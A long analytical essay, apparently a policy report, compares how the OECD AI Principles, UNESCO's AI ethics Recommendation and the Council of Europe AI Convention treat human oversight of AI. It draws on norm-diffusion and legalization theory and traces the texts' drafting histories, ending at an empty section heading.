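# Human oversight in the OECD AI Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Council of Europe AI Convention

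## Why does it matter which international organization states a norm?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the direct involvement of people who can review, correct, overrule or stop an AI system or its individual outputs. Since 2019 three international organizations have adopted texts that call for it in some form. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum for economic and social policy with 38 member countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, and revised it in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021, before the printed edition came out. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states that is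 separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law.

The texts overlap a good deal in what governments are asked to do, but they differ in who can join, how exact the wording is, and what happens after a government joins. Much of that difference comes from the organizations that issued them rather than from the idea of human oversight.

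### Human oversight, institutional oversight and human authority

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to identify benefit payments to stop. A caseworker who reads each proposed stop and can refuse it provides human oversight. Institutional oversight is supervision by regulators, auditors, courts and similar bodies, without a person checking each decision. In this example, a data protection authority might audit the system every year, and a court might hear appeals from people who lost their benefits.

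Both serve the wider human-authority norm, which is that consequential decisions remain under the effective authority of people, whatever AI systems can do. But neither guarantees it. The caseworker might have ninety seconds per file, no access to the system's reasons and a manager who queries every refusal. Human oversight would still exist on paper, since a person signs off every stop, but it would be odd to say that the caseworker is deciding. Conversely, the agency might drop case-by-case review while ministers and parliament keep a real power to change the system's rules or switch it off. It is debatable whether that would be enough for human authority.

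The distinction matters because "oversight" can mean many things. In the Explanatory Report published with its convention, the Council of Europe (2024) counts human oversight as one kind of oversight, alongside supervisory authorities, audits, technical standards and even education programmes. A government could build a good deal of oversight in this sense before it put anyone in a position to overrule an AI system's output.

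### How a norm spreads

The idea that norms need a platform comes from two political scientists, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. What separates norms from other rules, on their account, is a sense of "ought": other people disapprove when someone breaks one. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers look for the justifications that norms provoke. When the United States explained why it felt it had to keep land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognized a growing norm against them. Without the norm there would have been nothing to explain. (It kept the mines, though, which is why Finnemore and Sikkink treat the strength of a norm and the behaviour of states as separate things to measure.)

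They divide the life of a norm into three stages:

- In *norm emergence*, campaigners whom they call norm entrepreneurs persuade some states to adopt a new standard.
- In a *norm cascade*, those early states and their allies press the rest to follow, and adoption speeds up. States join partly to look legitimate at home and abroad, partly to conform, and partly because their leaders want others to think well of them.
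- In *internalization*, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Few people now discuss whether women should be able to vote.

A tipping point separates a norm's emergence from its cascade. Women's suffrage is the main historical case. Between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, 20 states adopted it, none without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some with no such pressure at home. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported it, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

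In both cases the tipping point came when about a third of the world's states had accepted the norm, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip earlier. They call this a tentative hypothesis and say that no one has yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. A third is also not enough by itself, because it matters which states have joined. A "critical" state is one without which the purpose of the norm fails, or one with unusual moral standing. France and Britain were critical for the land mine ban because they made land mines, and South Africa under Nelson Mandela was critical because other governments, especially in Africa, paid attention to it. A norm can cascade without the agreement of every critical state, as the land mine ban did when the United States refused to join the treaty.

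By the same reasoning, the critical states for a norm about AI are those whose companies build the most capable systems, above all the United States and China. A norm of human authority supported by a hundred other governments but by neither of these two would be in roughly the same position as a land mine ban without the states that make land mines.

Finnemore and Sikkink's theory is harder to apply to AI because they wrote about standards for the behaviour of states, such as who may vote and which weapons an army may use. A state that adopts such a norm can usually carry it out itself. Most AI systems, however, belong to companies, so a government that endorses human oversight does not change those systems unless it also passes a law, sets a procurement rule or persuades the companies. The number of endorsing governments is therefore less informative for AI than it was for land mines.

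The content of the human oversight norm may not help it spread either. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument that norms travel best across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm through a short chain of cause and effect, or when they concern legal equality of opportunity. A photograph of a land mine victim shows the harm immediately, whereas the harm from a caseworker approving a machine's decisions without reading them comes later and is harder to see or photograph. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, disputed this kind of argument, replying that those weapons are no more terrible than others that states still permit. If a norm's content does little to help it spread, more depends on the organizations that promote it.

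### What a platform does to a norm

An organizational platform is the organization through which supporters of a norm promote it. Some campaigners build their own. Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker behind the first Geneva Convention, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Many others work through existing organizations that also do other work, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that this other work can shape the norm. They cite the World Bank, whose many economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

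An organization can also give a norm a fixed form by writing it into its rules. Governments can then point to those rules when they argue about what counts as a violation, and they may have a procedure for coordinating their disapproval. Finnemore and Sikkink think that most norms need this step before they can reach a tipping point, though women's suffrage reached one without it.

The OECD has existed since 1961 and describes its work as addressing the economic, social and environmental challenges of globalisation. Its members are mostly in Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and do not include China. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not binding but carry a political commitment and an expectation that governments will do their best to follow them. For AI, it adopted a Recommendation, which non-members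 can also accept. Any government that has formally accepted it is called an Adherent.

The economic purpose of the OECD AI Principles is clear in the preamble, where the OECD Council speaks of preserving incentives to innovate and of making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The choice of vocabulary also suggests this purpose. OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post about the 2024 revision, explains that the organization preferred terms such as fairness and transparency to the word "ethics" because it saw ethics as varying between cultures and therefore subjective.

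UNESCO's Recommendation has "ethics" in its title. UNESCO's 1945 constitution gives it the purpose of contributing to peace through education, science and culture, so as to further respect for justice, the rule of law and human rights. Every member of the United Nations has a right to join, and IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) put the membership at 193 states when the AI text passed. According to UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), the General Conference, where each state has one vote, needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention, which states must then ratify, but only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation. If a draft convention falls short of two-thirds, the Conference can turn it into a recommendation. The preamble to UNESCO (2021) records that the Conference asked for a recommendation on AI from the start, in November 2019.

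No government has to sign a UNESCO recommendation. The Conference votes, and the text then goes to all the members, keen or not.

The Council of Europe works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 46 member states when it adopted the AI convention, and it can draw up treaties that states outside Europe may join. Eleven such states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Argentina, took part in the negotiations and can sign on the same footing as the members and the European Union. Any other state can join only after the treaty is in force, and only if it is invited with the consent of every existing party. Here too, the organization's mandate set the scope of its text. According to the Council of Europe, the convention covers AI only where it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and does not expressly regulate the economic and market side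 of AI, which is much of the OECD's focus.

### Soft law, binding law and legalization

The OECD and UNESCO texts are soft law, meaning agreed international standards that carry political weight but are not legally binding. The Council of Europe convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it. Signing a convention signals that a state intends to ratify it later but typically creates no legal duty to carry out its terms, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

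It is tempting to conclude that the convention is strong and the other two are weak. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, give good reasons to go more slowly. They split the "hardness" of an international rule into three properties, each a matter of degree:

- *Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds states, so that others can judge their conduct under international law.
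- *Precision* is the extent to which a rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct that it requires, allows or forbids.
- *Delegation* is the extent to which states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, the authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and perhaps to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1963 is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West agreement on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and expressly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues rate an earlier Council of Europe framework convention, on national minorities, high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. The AI treaty has the same legal form, so it too may be binding without being precise or delegating much authority. Its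 drafters deliberately wrote its principles at what the Council of Europe calls "a high level of generality".

A government may be free to ignore a soft-law recommendation but still have duties in responding to it. Under the UNESCO constitution printed in the 1996 manual, members must submit each recommendation to their own authorities within a year and report on what they have done about it.

Governments sometimes choose weak forms on purpose. Abbott and colleagues observe that arrangements in the middle of their range are common where states disagree about a norm and guard their sovereignty. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argue that softer forms have advantages and that governments often prefer them. The OECD post similarly argues that because the OECD's principles are non-binding, each country can adapt them to its circumstances at a manageable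 pace. Binding or more precise texts also sometimes follow soft ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was an aspiration, but a binding covenant on civil and political rights later spelled out many of its ideas. States added a precise protocol to the vague 1985 framework treaty on the ozone layer within two years.

### Three yardsticks

Taken together, these two bodies of work suggest three ways to compare the platforms: diffusion, specificity and follow-up monitoring.

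Diffusion is the spread of the norm. It comes from the life-cycle theory, and it has two parts: the governments that commit to a text, and the laws and agreements that take up its content. Content can travel without any signatures. The Council of Europe took the convention's definition of an AI system from the OECD, for instance. (A definition is not an oversight clause, of course, and the one can spread without the other.)

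The one-third rule offers a rough way to compare commitments. The world has about 193 states, so a third is about 65. The OECD has 38 members, about a fifth of all states, so it needs non-members to reach a third. The Council of Europe's 46 members and the eleven non-members that helped negotiate its convention make 57, so even if all of them ratified it, the convention would need other states to join. The UNESCO Recommendation had the support of more than a third of states on the day of the vote.

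That last result shows why simply counting the states behind a norm is misleading. A conference vote, a formal adherence and a ratification demand different things of a state and oblige it to different degrees. IPS pointed out at the time that some of the states behind the UNESCO text, which rejects AI for mass surveillance, were known to practise it. Entry into force, which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as a sign that a treaty's norm has reached critical mass, is not a reliable sign here either, because the AI convention needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members.

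Specificity is how exactly a text sets out who must do what, for which decisions and with which exceptions. It applies what Abbott and colleagues call precision to human oversight. Specificity matters more between states than within them. A national legislature can write "do not drive recklessly" and leave the courts to work out what that means. Internationally there is often no such court, and the government that has to follow a vague rule is usually the one that interprets it. Scholars whom Finnemore and Sikkink cite also expect clear norms to be more effective than ambiguous ones. But a specific rule need not be strict. For example, a rule that required a named official to approve every automated parking fine would be very specific but do next to nothing for human authority.

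Follow-up monitoring is how an organization finds out, and reports publicly, what governments have done in response to a text. It is the most important part of delegation here because none of the three texts sets up its own court. On Abbott and colleagues' scale of such powers, public monitoring ranks above confidential monitoring, and both rank above only issuing statements. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross taught soldiers the new rules through their governments, and it collected and published information about violations to press the violators to conform.

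| Yardstick | High result | Low result |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | At least a third of the world's states have each made a commitment, the leading AI powers among them, and laws or later agreements repeat the content on oversight | A small or regional group has committed, critical states are missing, and the content appears nowhere else |
| Specificity | Two careful readers would agree on who has to provide human oversight, for which decisions, and whether they have done so | No one could tell from the wording whether a government or company had complied |
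| Follow-up monitoring | A body other than the government itself checks each named government at fixed intervals and publishes what it finds | Governments describe their own policies if and when they like, and nobody assesses them |

Governments may well have to trade these features off against each other. Exact duties and public scrutiny are most likely to deter a reluctant state, so an organization that insists on them may end up with fewer members, and one that wants every state to join may have to settle for vague wording. Precision and delegation can also conflict. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later article, notes that high precision may go with low delegation. States that settle more in the text leave less for anyone else to decide.

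## What do the OECD AI Principles say about human oversight?

The OECD AI Principles run to about five pages, and oversight comes up by name only once, in principle 1.2(b). Two other provisions bear on it: principle 1.4(b), which the OECD added in 2024 and which deals with overriding or retiring AI systems, and principle 1.5 on accountability. The main differences between the OECD text of 2019 and the OECD text now in force are these:

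| Provision | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2(b): example of a safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| 1.2(b): risks named | None | Use outside the intended purpose, and intentional or unintentional misuse |
| 1.4(b): overriding or retiring a system | No such provision | Mechanisms, "as appropriate", for systems that risk undue harm or behave in undesired ways |
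| 1.5: accountability | One sentence | Nearly the same sentence, plus traceability and risk management, both moved from 1.4 |

### How strong is principle 1.2(b)?

Principle 1.2 concerns AI actors, the organizations and individuals who play an active part in building or running AI systems. Under 1.2(a), they should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Principle 1.2(b) opens with "To this end", so human oversight is only a means of protecting those values. The key terms are undefined, but in ordinary English to determine something is to decide it, so "human determination" most naturally means that a person makes the final decision. Both versions also refer only to a "capacity", which people can have without using it.

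The words "such as" weaken the clause most, because they make human oversight only an example of the "mechanisms and safeguards" that AI actors should implement. On an explanatory page about the 2019 principle, the OECD listed human determination alongside human rights impact assessments, codes of ethical conduct and quality labels. A company could therefore carry out an impact assessment, obtain a label, give nobody the power to change the system's decisions, and still say that it had followed 1.2(b). However, human oversight is the only safeguard that the clause names, so a company that left it out would need to explain why.

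The choice of "should" over "shall" in Principle 1.2(b) makes no legal difference, because the whole Recommendation is non-binding. The principle still recommends putting safeguards in place, which is stronger than the wording on research funding, where governments only "should consider" public investment.

The phrase "appropriate to the context" lets the safeguard vary with the stakes. In *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, a guidance page, the OECD notes that some risks need a higher standard of prevention than others. This seems sensible, since nobody needs to approve each decision of a spam filter, and the same phrase supports a demand for careful review where an AI system proposes to stop someone's benefits. But the text appoints no one to judge what the context requires. In practice the AI actor, which usually pays for the reviewers, makes the first judgment.

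"Consistent with the state of the art" ties the clause to current technique, so the standard could rise as better tools for inspecting AI systems appear, but it could also fall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible for AI agents, which carry out long chains of actions by themselves. Its guidance describes human oversight as people making decisions at set intervention points, combined with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, and lets developers relax the approval requirements for an agent that has proved reliable. If that is now the state of the art, an AI actor could let an agent take thousands of steps without asking anyone and still be consistent with 1.2(b).

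In its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD (2024) recorded that the main difficulty for adhering governments was turning high-level principles like these into practical measures.

### The power to override or retire a system

Under a clause added to principle 1.4 in 2024, mechanisms should make it possible to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The 2019 version of the principle contained nothing about taking control of a system that goes wrong, although the definition of an AI system's lifecycle did mention that the decision to retire a system could come at any point while it was running.

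These conditions are broad, since a system only has to risk causing harm. "Undesired behaviour" might include conduct that harms no one, though the text doesn't specify whose wishes count. However, "undue" harm implies that some harm is acceptable. Two other qualifiers also leave room to avoid the requirement, because the mechanisms should exist "as appropriate" and apply "as needed".

The clause that the Council adopted also does not mention people. In the background note printed with the Recommendation, the OECD describes the aim as ensuring that systems can be overridden, repaired or decommissioned "by human interaction", but it warns that such additional material does not necessarily reflect its members' official views. On the adopted wording alone, an automatic cut-off that shuts a system down when its error rate passes a limit would be enough.

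The power to stop a system differs from the power to review its decisions. In the earlier example of a welfare agency that uses AI to pick out benefit payments to stop, a manager can prevent further mistakes by turning the system off, but this does not restore the payments it has already stopped. A caseworker who reviews files can correct a mistake for one claimant, but the system remains unchanged when the caseworker opens the next file. The two also need different information. The caseworker needs the claimant's record and the reasons for the proposal, while the manager needs figures on how the system performs across all claimants, since a pattern of errors may be invisible in any single file. The manager may also hesitate to turn the system off if the agency no longer has the staff to do the work by hand.

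*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts the ability to stop an AI system as one element of human control, alongside others such as adequate training for its users. It also includes a check on whether anyone has identified the limits at which a person must intervene and the AI must stop completely. The OECD clause sets no such limits and does not call on AI actors to set them.

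"Override" comes closest to review, because it could mean replacing a single output. But the clause refers to overriding the AI system, and only when the system is risky or misbehaving. It gives no clear support to a caseworker who disagrees with a normally functioning system about one claimant. Principle 1.3 on transparency helps a little, since it says that people adversely affected by an AI system should receive information that enables them to challenge its output, but it does not specify that a human has to hear the challenge.

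### What accountability adds

Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, depending on their roles and the context. Those principles include 1.2(b), so someone should be answerable if its safeguards are missing. In the 2024 report, the OECD explains accountability as an expectation that organizations or individuals will make sure their systems function properly, show this through their actions, and act to get a better result after a bad one.

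The 2024 version of 1.5 also includes traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outputs and answer inquiries. This is probably the most useful part for human oversight, because reviewers need those records to do their work. The OECD moved traceability and risk management from principle 1.4 because it said both apply to all the principles. The move changed the provisions' location more than their requirements. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, had sorted 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from around the world under the OECD headings. After the revision, the share under accountability rose to 32 percent, largely because rules on risk moved to that heading.

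Accountability can exist without human oversight. A company can keep complete logs, answer every inquiry and compensate people for every mistake while its system decides every case without human involvement. The OECD's examples of governments putting Principle 1.5, on accountability, into practice include Spain's agency for the supervision of AI and the algorithm unit in the Dutch data protection authority, both of which provide institutional oversight.

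### Who is supposed to act

The principles in section 1 of the Recommendation, including everything above, are mainly for AI actors. The OECD Council "calls on" all AI actors to promote and implement the principles according to their roles, and also recommends that Adherents promote and implement them. Section 2 is for governments and covers research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. None of its five recommendations mentions human oversight. The closest provision is that governments should review their regulatory frameworks, but its stated purpose is to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI.

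The task of governments that committed to the OECD AI Principles is to "promote and implement" them, which could mean passing a statute or publishing a page of guidance. These governments mostly do not have to provide human oversight themselves. But a public body that deploys an AI system is itself an AI actor, so the safeguards in 1.2(b) apply directly to a welfare agency that uses one.

The text also does not specify who should do the overseeing. It could be an engineer at the developer, an employee of the agency or somebody else. These people would have very different powers over a given decision.

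### How the OECD wrote and revised the text

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to set up an expert group. The group had more than 50 members from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and academia. According to the OECD list of participants, its chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and in Dubai. The committee turned the group's work into a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft in March 2019. Ministers adopted it that May.

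The first revision, in November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The revised definition allowed objectives to be "explicit or implicit" and no longer included the word "human", which the OECD presented as a clarification. The phrase "capacity for human determination" was still in 1.2(b) after this revision, so it disappeared in the second, which the Council adopted on 3 May 2024.

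The report to the Council, dated 24 April 2024, gives most of the reasons for that second revision. For 1.2(b), the OECD pointed to the risk that people might repurpose AI systems for tasks outside their design, use them for cyber-attacks or disinformation, or misuse them by mistake. The report suggested that, in light of these risks, the principle could call for "robust mechanisms and safeguards, including the capacity for human agency and oversight". The Council adopted a softer clause. It left out "robust" and kept "such as" instead of "including", which would have made oversight part of what the principle calls for.

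The report gave a different reason for the override clause, citing discussions about the risk of humans losing control over AI systems, a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held in November 2023. This does not fit well with the OECD post on the revision, which describes the principles as addressing tangible risks such as privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". In 2024 many people would have considered loss of control hypothetical. Perhaps the clause was easy to accept because it is useful even if that risk is hypothetical, since an operator also needs to be able to turn off a system that is merely faulty.

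The OECD did not explain in the report to the Council, the background note or the post why it dropped "determination". The report's summary of the changes that Principle 1.2 needed covers privacy, disinformation and misuse, but not the new phrase. Giardini and Fritz noted the replacement at the time but did not explain it either.

### Is "agency and oversight" more or less than "determination"?

One reason to think the new phrase requires more than "determination" is that it covers more situations. "Determination" fits a system that makes decisions, such as whether to stop a payment, but it fits a chatbot badly. If someone uses a chatbot to mass-produce disinformation, there is no single decision to reserve for a person, but there is still plenty for a person to oversee. "Agency" may also cover the people affected by a system. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), an overview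 of research, treats human agency and human oversight as related but not interchangeable. AI systems can limit agency by deceiving or manipulating their users, which a rule about who takes the final decision would not address. The overview also describes human oversight as giving people a "supervisory and decision-making role". If the OECD meant the same, the new phrase still includes determination.

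The argument that the 2024 wording requires less is that oversight is an activity, whereas determination is a result. If the welfare agency lets its system stop payments automatically and a supervisor checks a sample every Friday, that is a form of oversight, much like the batch review in the Singapore Consensus, but the system still determined every case. Under the 2019 wording, the agency would have had to argue that human determination was inappropriate in this context or that another safeguard was sufficient. Under the 2024 wording, it can say that it has the safeguard the clause names.

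It is also possible that the OECD saw no difference between "human determination" and "human intervention and oversight". Its explanatory page used both phrases and glossed the first as a "human in the loop". AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) reproduced an OECD announcement that already described the safeguard as "enabling human intervention where necessary", which is weaker than a final decision by a person. So the OECD seems unlikely to have weakened the safeguard deliberately.

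Still, governments and companies will follow the wording rather than the intention behind it. The new phrase is probably an improvement for generative AI and for misuse. For decisions about individual people, it seems weaker than the old one, because "oversight" includes arrangements in which a person only steps in after the fact. The practical loss is limited, since "such as" already allowed AI actors to choose another safeguard in 2019. But campaigners who want people to keep the final decision can now quote only a superseded version of the OECD text in support.

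## What does the UNESCO Recommendation say about human oversight?

"Human oversight and determination" is one of ten principles in UNESCO's Recommendation and covers only two of its 141 numbered paragraphs, 35 and 36. Some of the Recommendation's strongest wording on keeping decisions with people is in the paragraphs on proportionality, transparency and health care, so anyone who reads only the principle will underestimate how much the text says about oversight. UNESCO wrote mainly for governments, as both lawmakers and users of AI, whereas the OECD's principles are mainly for AI actors.

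### Someone must always be responsible

Under paragraph 35, governments should make sure that ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system, at any stage of its life cycle, can rest with "physical persons" or "existing legal entities". The same applies to responsibility for remedies. Because a company or a ministry is a legal entity, no individual has to be held responsible. If a welfare agency's system wrongly stops a payment, for example, it is enough that the claimant can hold the agency liable.

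The paragraph's other sentence, which opens with "Human oversight refers thus", extends the term from individual oversight to "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". The word "thus" suggests that the Recommendation treats oversight as a part of accountability. The word is odd, because someone can be answerable for a system that nobody is watching.

Neither paragraph explains what individual oversight involves, such as when a person should step in or whether that person can overrule the system. Nor does either define "public oversight", which could mean supervision by public bodies, a form of institutional oversight, or scrutiny by the public. Paragraph 62 supports the first meaning, since it calls for data protection authorities and similar bodies to monitor AI in sensitive fields. Paragraph 53 supports the second, since it calls for public authorities' impact assessments to let citizens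 take part. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves governments to decide how much of either they need.

Paragraph 42 adds that responsibility should fall on AI actors according to their role. UNESCO counts end-users as AI actors, so the caseworker with ninety seconds per file could be held responsible. The reference to roles helps the caseworker, since the agency set the time limit. Still, the Recommendation does not require that people have had enough time and information to control a decision before they are held responsible for it.

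### Handing over control

Under paragraph 36, people may choose to rely on AI systems for reasons of efficacy, but "the decision to cede ...", because an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The paragraph also states, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems."

The efficacy condition is easy to meet, because almost any organization that buys an AI system expects it to work better or faster than what it had before. UNESCO also does not explain whether a context is limited by subject matter, length of time, number of decisions or something else. "Humans" could refer to almost anyone. The person who cedes control over benefit payments will usually be a minister or a manager, and the claimant may have had no say.

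The Recommendation says that the decision to hand over control "remains" a human one, so people should presumably be able to reverse it. However, the Recommendation has no counterpart to the OECD clause on overriding or decommissioning AI systems, so it does not call for maintaining the ability to take back control, for example by retaining enough caseworkers.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

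The Recommendation's strongest general wording on human oversight is in paragraph 26, under the heading of proportionality. It says that "final human determination should apply" where the effects of a decision are understood to be permanent or hard to undo, or where life and death may be at stake. Checking a weekly sample of the system's decisions would not meet this standard. The clause goes further than the OECD's 2019 wording, which mentioned only a "capacity" for human determination.

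The Recommendation calls for a final human determination when a decision is "understood" to have an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse, but it does not say whose understanding counts. Stopping a family's benefit looks easy to reverse, since the agency can pay the arrears, but a family that has lost its home in the meantime may not get it back. The agency therefore needs a person to make the decision only if it counts the loss of the home as well as the missed payments. Even then, a caseworker who approves each stop after ninety seconds has arguably made the final determination, because the Recommendation sets no standard for how well the person has to decide.

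Paragraphs 26 and 36 also don't quite match, because UNESCO allows for exceptions in paragraph 36 ("as a rule") but not in paragraph 26. A car's automatic emergency brake makes what may be a life-and-death decision before the driver can react. This fits easily among the exceptions to paragraph 36, but under the wording of paragraph 26 a person should have decided. Counting the engineers' choice of braking conditions as that decision doesn't solve the problem, because by the same logic people have decided everything that any approved AI system does. It is probably better to read an exception for emergencies into paragraph 26, since UNESCO asks readers to treat its principles as complementary.

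For social scoring and mass surveillance, UNESCO relies on no human check at all. AI systems simply should not serve those purposes.

### No legal personality for AI systems

An entity has legal personality if it can hold rights and duties, as a company does when it owns property or defends a lawsuit. If an AI system had legal personality, its developer might argue that the system owed any compensation for harm. Under paragraph 68, AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves", and ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons. Governments only have to "take into account" these points when they write regulations. But because of the word "existing" in paragraph 35, a government can't satisfy that paragraph by inventing a new kind of legal entity for AI.

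The clause concerns formal status, and an AI system can have a great deal of power without it. Paragraph 68 doesn't prevent a company from being the responsible legal person while an AI system makes most of its decisions.

### Courts, health care and work

UNESCO applies oversight to particular fields very unevenly:

| Field | What governments should do | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Health care (paragraph 123) | Ensure that people always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI as an aid | Yes |
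| Courts (63) | Uphold "the principle of human oversight" when courts use AI | Not stated |
| Policing, welfare, employment and other sensitive uses (62) | Have oversight authorities monitor the social and economic impact of systems that the state acquires | No |
| Chatbots and robots that imitate people or animals (127) | Ensure that users can refuse the interaction and request human intervention | Only if the user asks |
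| Education (104) | Set strict requirements for AI that monitors learners or assesses their abilities | No |
| Economy and labour (116–120) | Support retraining, research and competitive markets | No |

The health care provision is the clearest in the Recommendation because it specifies the decisions and who takes them, and includes the word "always". The provision on courts mentions human oversight twice, but it refers back to a principle that doesn't require a judge to decide anything. A court could argue that it had chosen to rely on an AI system for efficacy and was still responsible for the rulings. Paragraph 26 probably rules out that argument for prison sentences, because time served can't be given back, but not for a small fine.

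The labour provisions do not cover AI systems that hire, rate or dismiss people. Workers affected by such systems would have to rely on paragraph 38, which is about transparency. Under that paragraph, anyone whose rights or freedoms are affected by a decision should have access to the reasons and be able to make their case to "a designated staff member" who can "review and correct the decision". This applies to companies as well as public bodies, and it is the closest the Recommendation comes to human oversight in the sense of a person who can overrule an individual output. However, the review happens only if someone complains, so people who don't know that they can object, or who are too ill or too busy, don't get one. The decision may also have taken effect before a person looks at it.

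### From "human control at all times" to the adopted text

UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020 to write a draft. Their background document, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), included a principle that UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology had proposed in 2019, "requiring human control at all times". Next to it was a note for the experts to consider situations in which human control could be detrimental. Elsewhere the document noted that constant control might be impossible and therefore made human control depend on attributing consequences to someone. This may be the source of the Recommendation's emphasis on responsibility.

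In UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May, the experts accepted that people would sometimes have to share control with AI systems, rather than adopting constant human control. A consultation that summer produced more than 50,000 comments, and governments received the revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in September. Their representatives negotiated from April 2021 and approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November without changing the wording of paragraphs 26, 35 and 36.

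| Point | May 2020 | September 2020 | June and November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing responsibility | "should always be possible" | "must always be possible" | Governments "should ensure that it is always possible" |
| Wider oversight | "public oversight" | "public oversight, as appropriate" | "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate" |
| Why people give up control | They "would have to share control" | They "would have to rely on AI systems" | They "would choose to rely on AI systems" |
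| Role of AI in decisions | "to assist humans" | People "can resort to AI systems" | People "can resort to AI systems" |
| What needs justifying | The choice of AI method | The choice of AI method | The choice to use AI at all, and the method |
| Final human determination | No provision | Life-and-death decisions | Also decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse |
| Ceding life-and-death decisions | No provision | No provision | Not "as a rule" |

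The main loss came in September 2020, when the experts removed the statement that AI systems should assist people in deciding and acting. A system that only assists leaves the decision to a person, but someone who "resorts to" a system may let it decide. The change from "have to" to "choose to" is harder to judge because it presents the handover as a human act instead of a necessity, but also allows it when people have an alternative.

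The wider scope of final human determination was the largest gain, and it came late. On 30 April 2021, in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), the advocacy group Global Partners Digital was still criticizing a clause that required human determination only for life-and-death decisions. It wanted the requirement to cover any AI decision that seriously affected someone's human rights, such as in criminal sentencing. The governments' first negotiating session covered only a small part of the text, so the change most likely came in the consultations that followed, which took more than 40 hours over three weeks and dealt with over 300 amendments.

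In a second post under the same title in August, GPD welcomed the new sentence about not ceding life-and-death decisions but still found the language too weak. It wanted human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious implications for human rights. This is a fair criticism of paragraph 36, but it overlooks the wider clause in paragraph 26, which arguably covers GPD's own example of sentencing. The two paragraphs still leave out important decisions that can be corrected later, such as a refused loan.

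It is unclear which governments asked for the wider clause. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records no dispute about paragraphs 26, 35 or 36. Many of its entries are objections that governments wanted on record, so the lack of one here may mean that everyone agreed, or only that no government asked the rapporteur to note an objection.

The clause on legal personality caused some disagreement. There was a "strong consensus" to keep it in order to uphold human oversight and determination, but Japan commented that governments should leave the question open because there was no international consensus and it might matter in future. The clause had already changed since the experts' first version, which also included the statement that "responsibility should not be delegated to an AI system". The adopted text omits this statement and refers to "ultimate"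 responsibility, which leaves more room for delegating the work itself.

Governments also softened the text around the oversight provisions. At Russia's request, they added that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", although several thought this was obvious. They also replaced the "right to be aware" of an algorithmic decision, which was in the September 2020 draft, with a statement that people "should be fully informed" of it. However, the adopted text gives people a better route to a remedy because it provides for a staff member who can correct the decision, which the September draft did not.

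### A limit on delegation, or a rule about blame?

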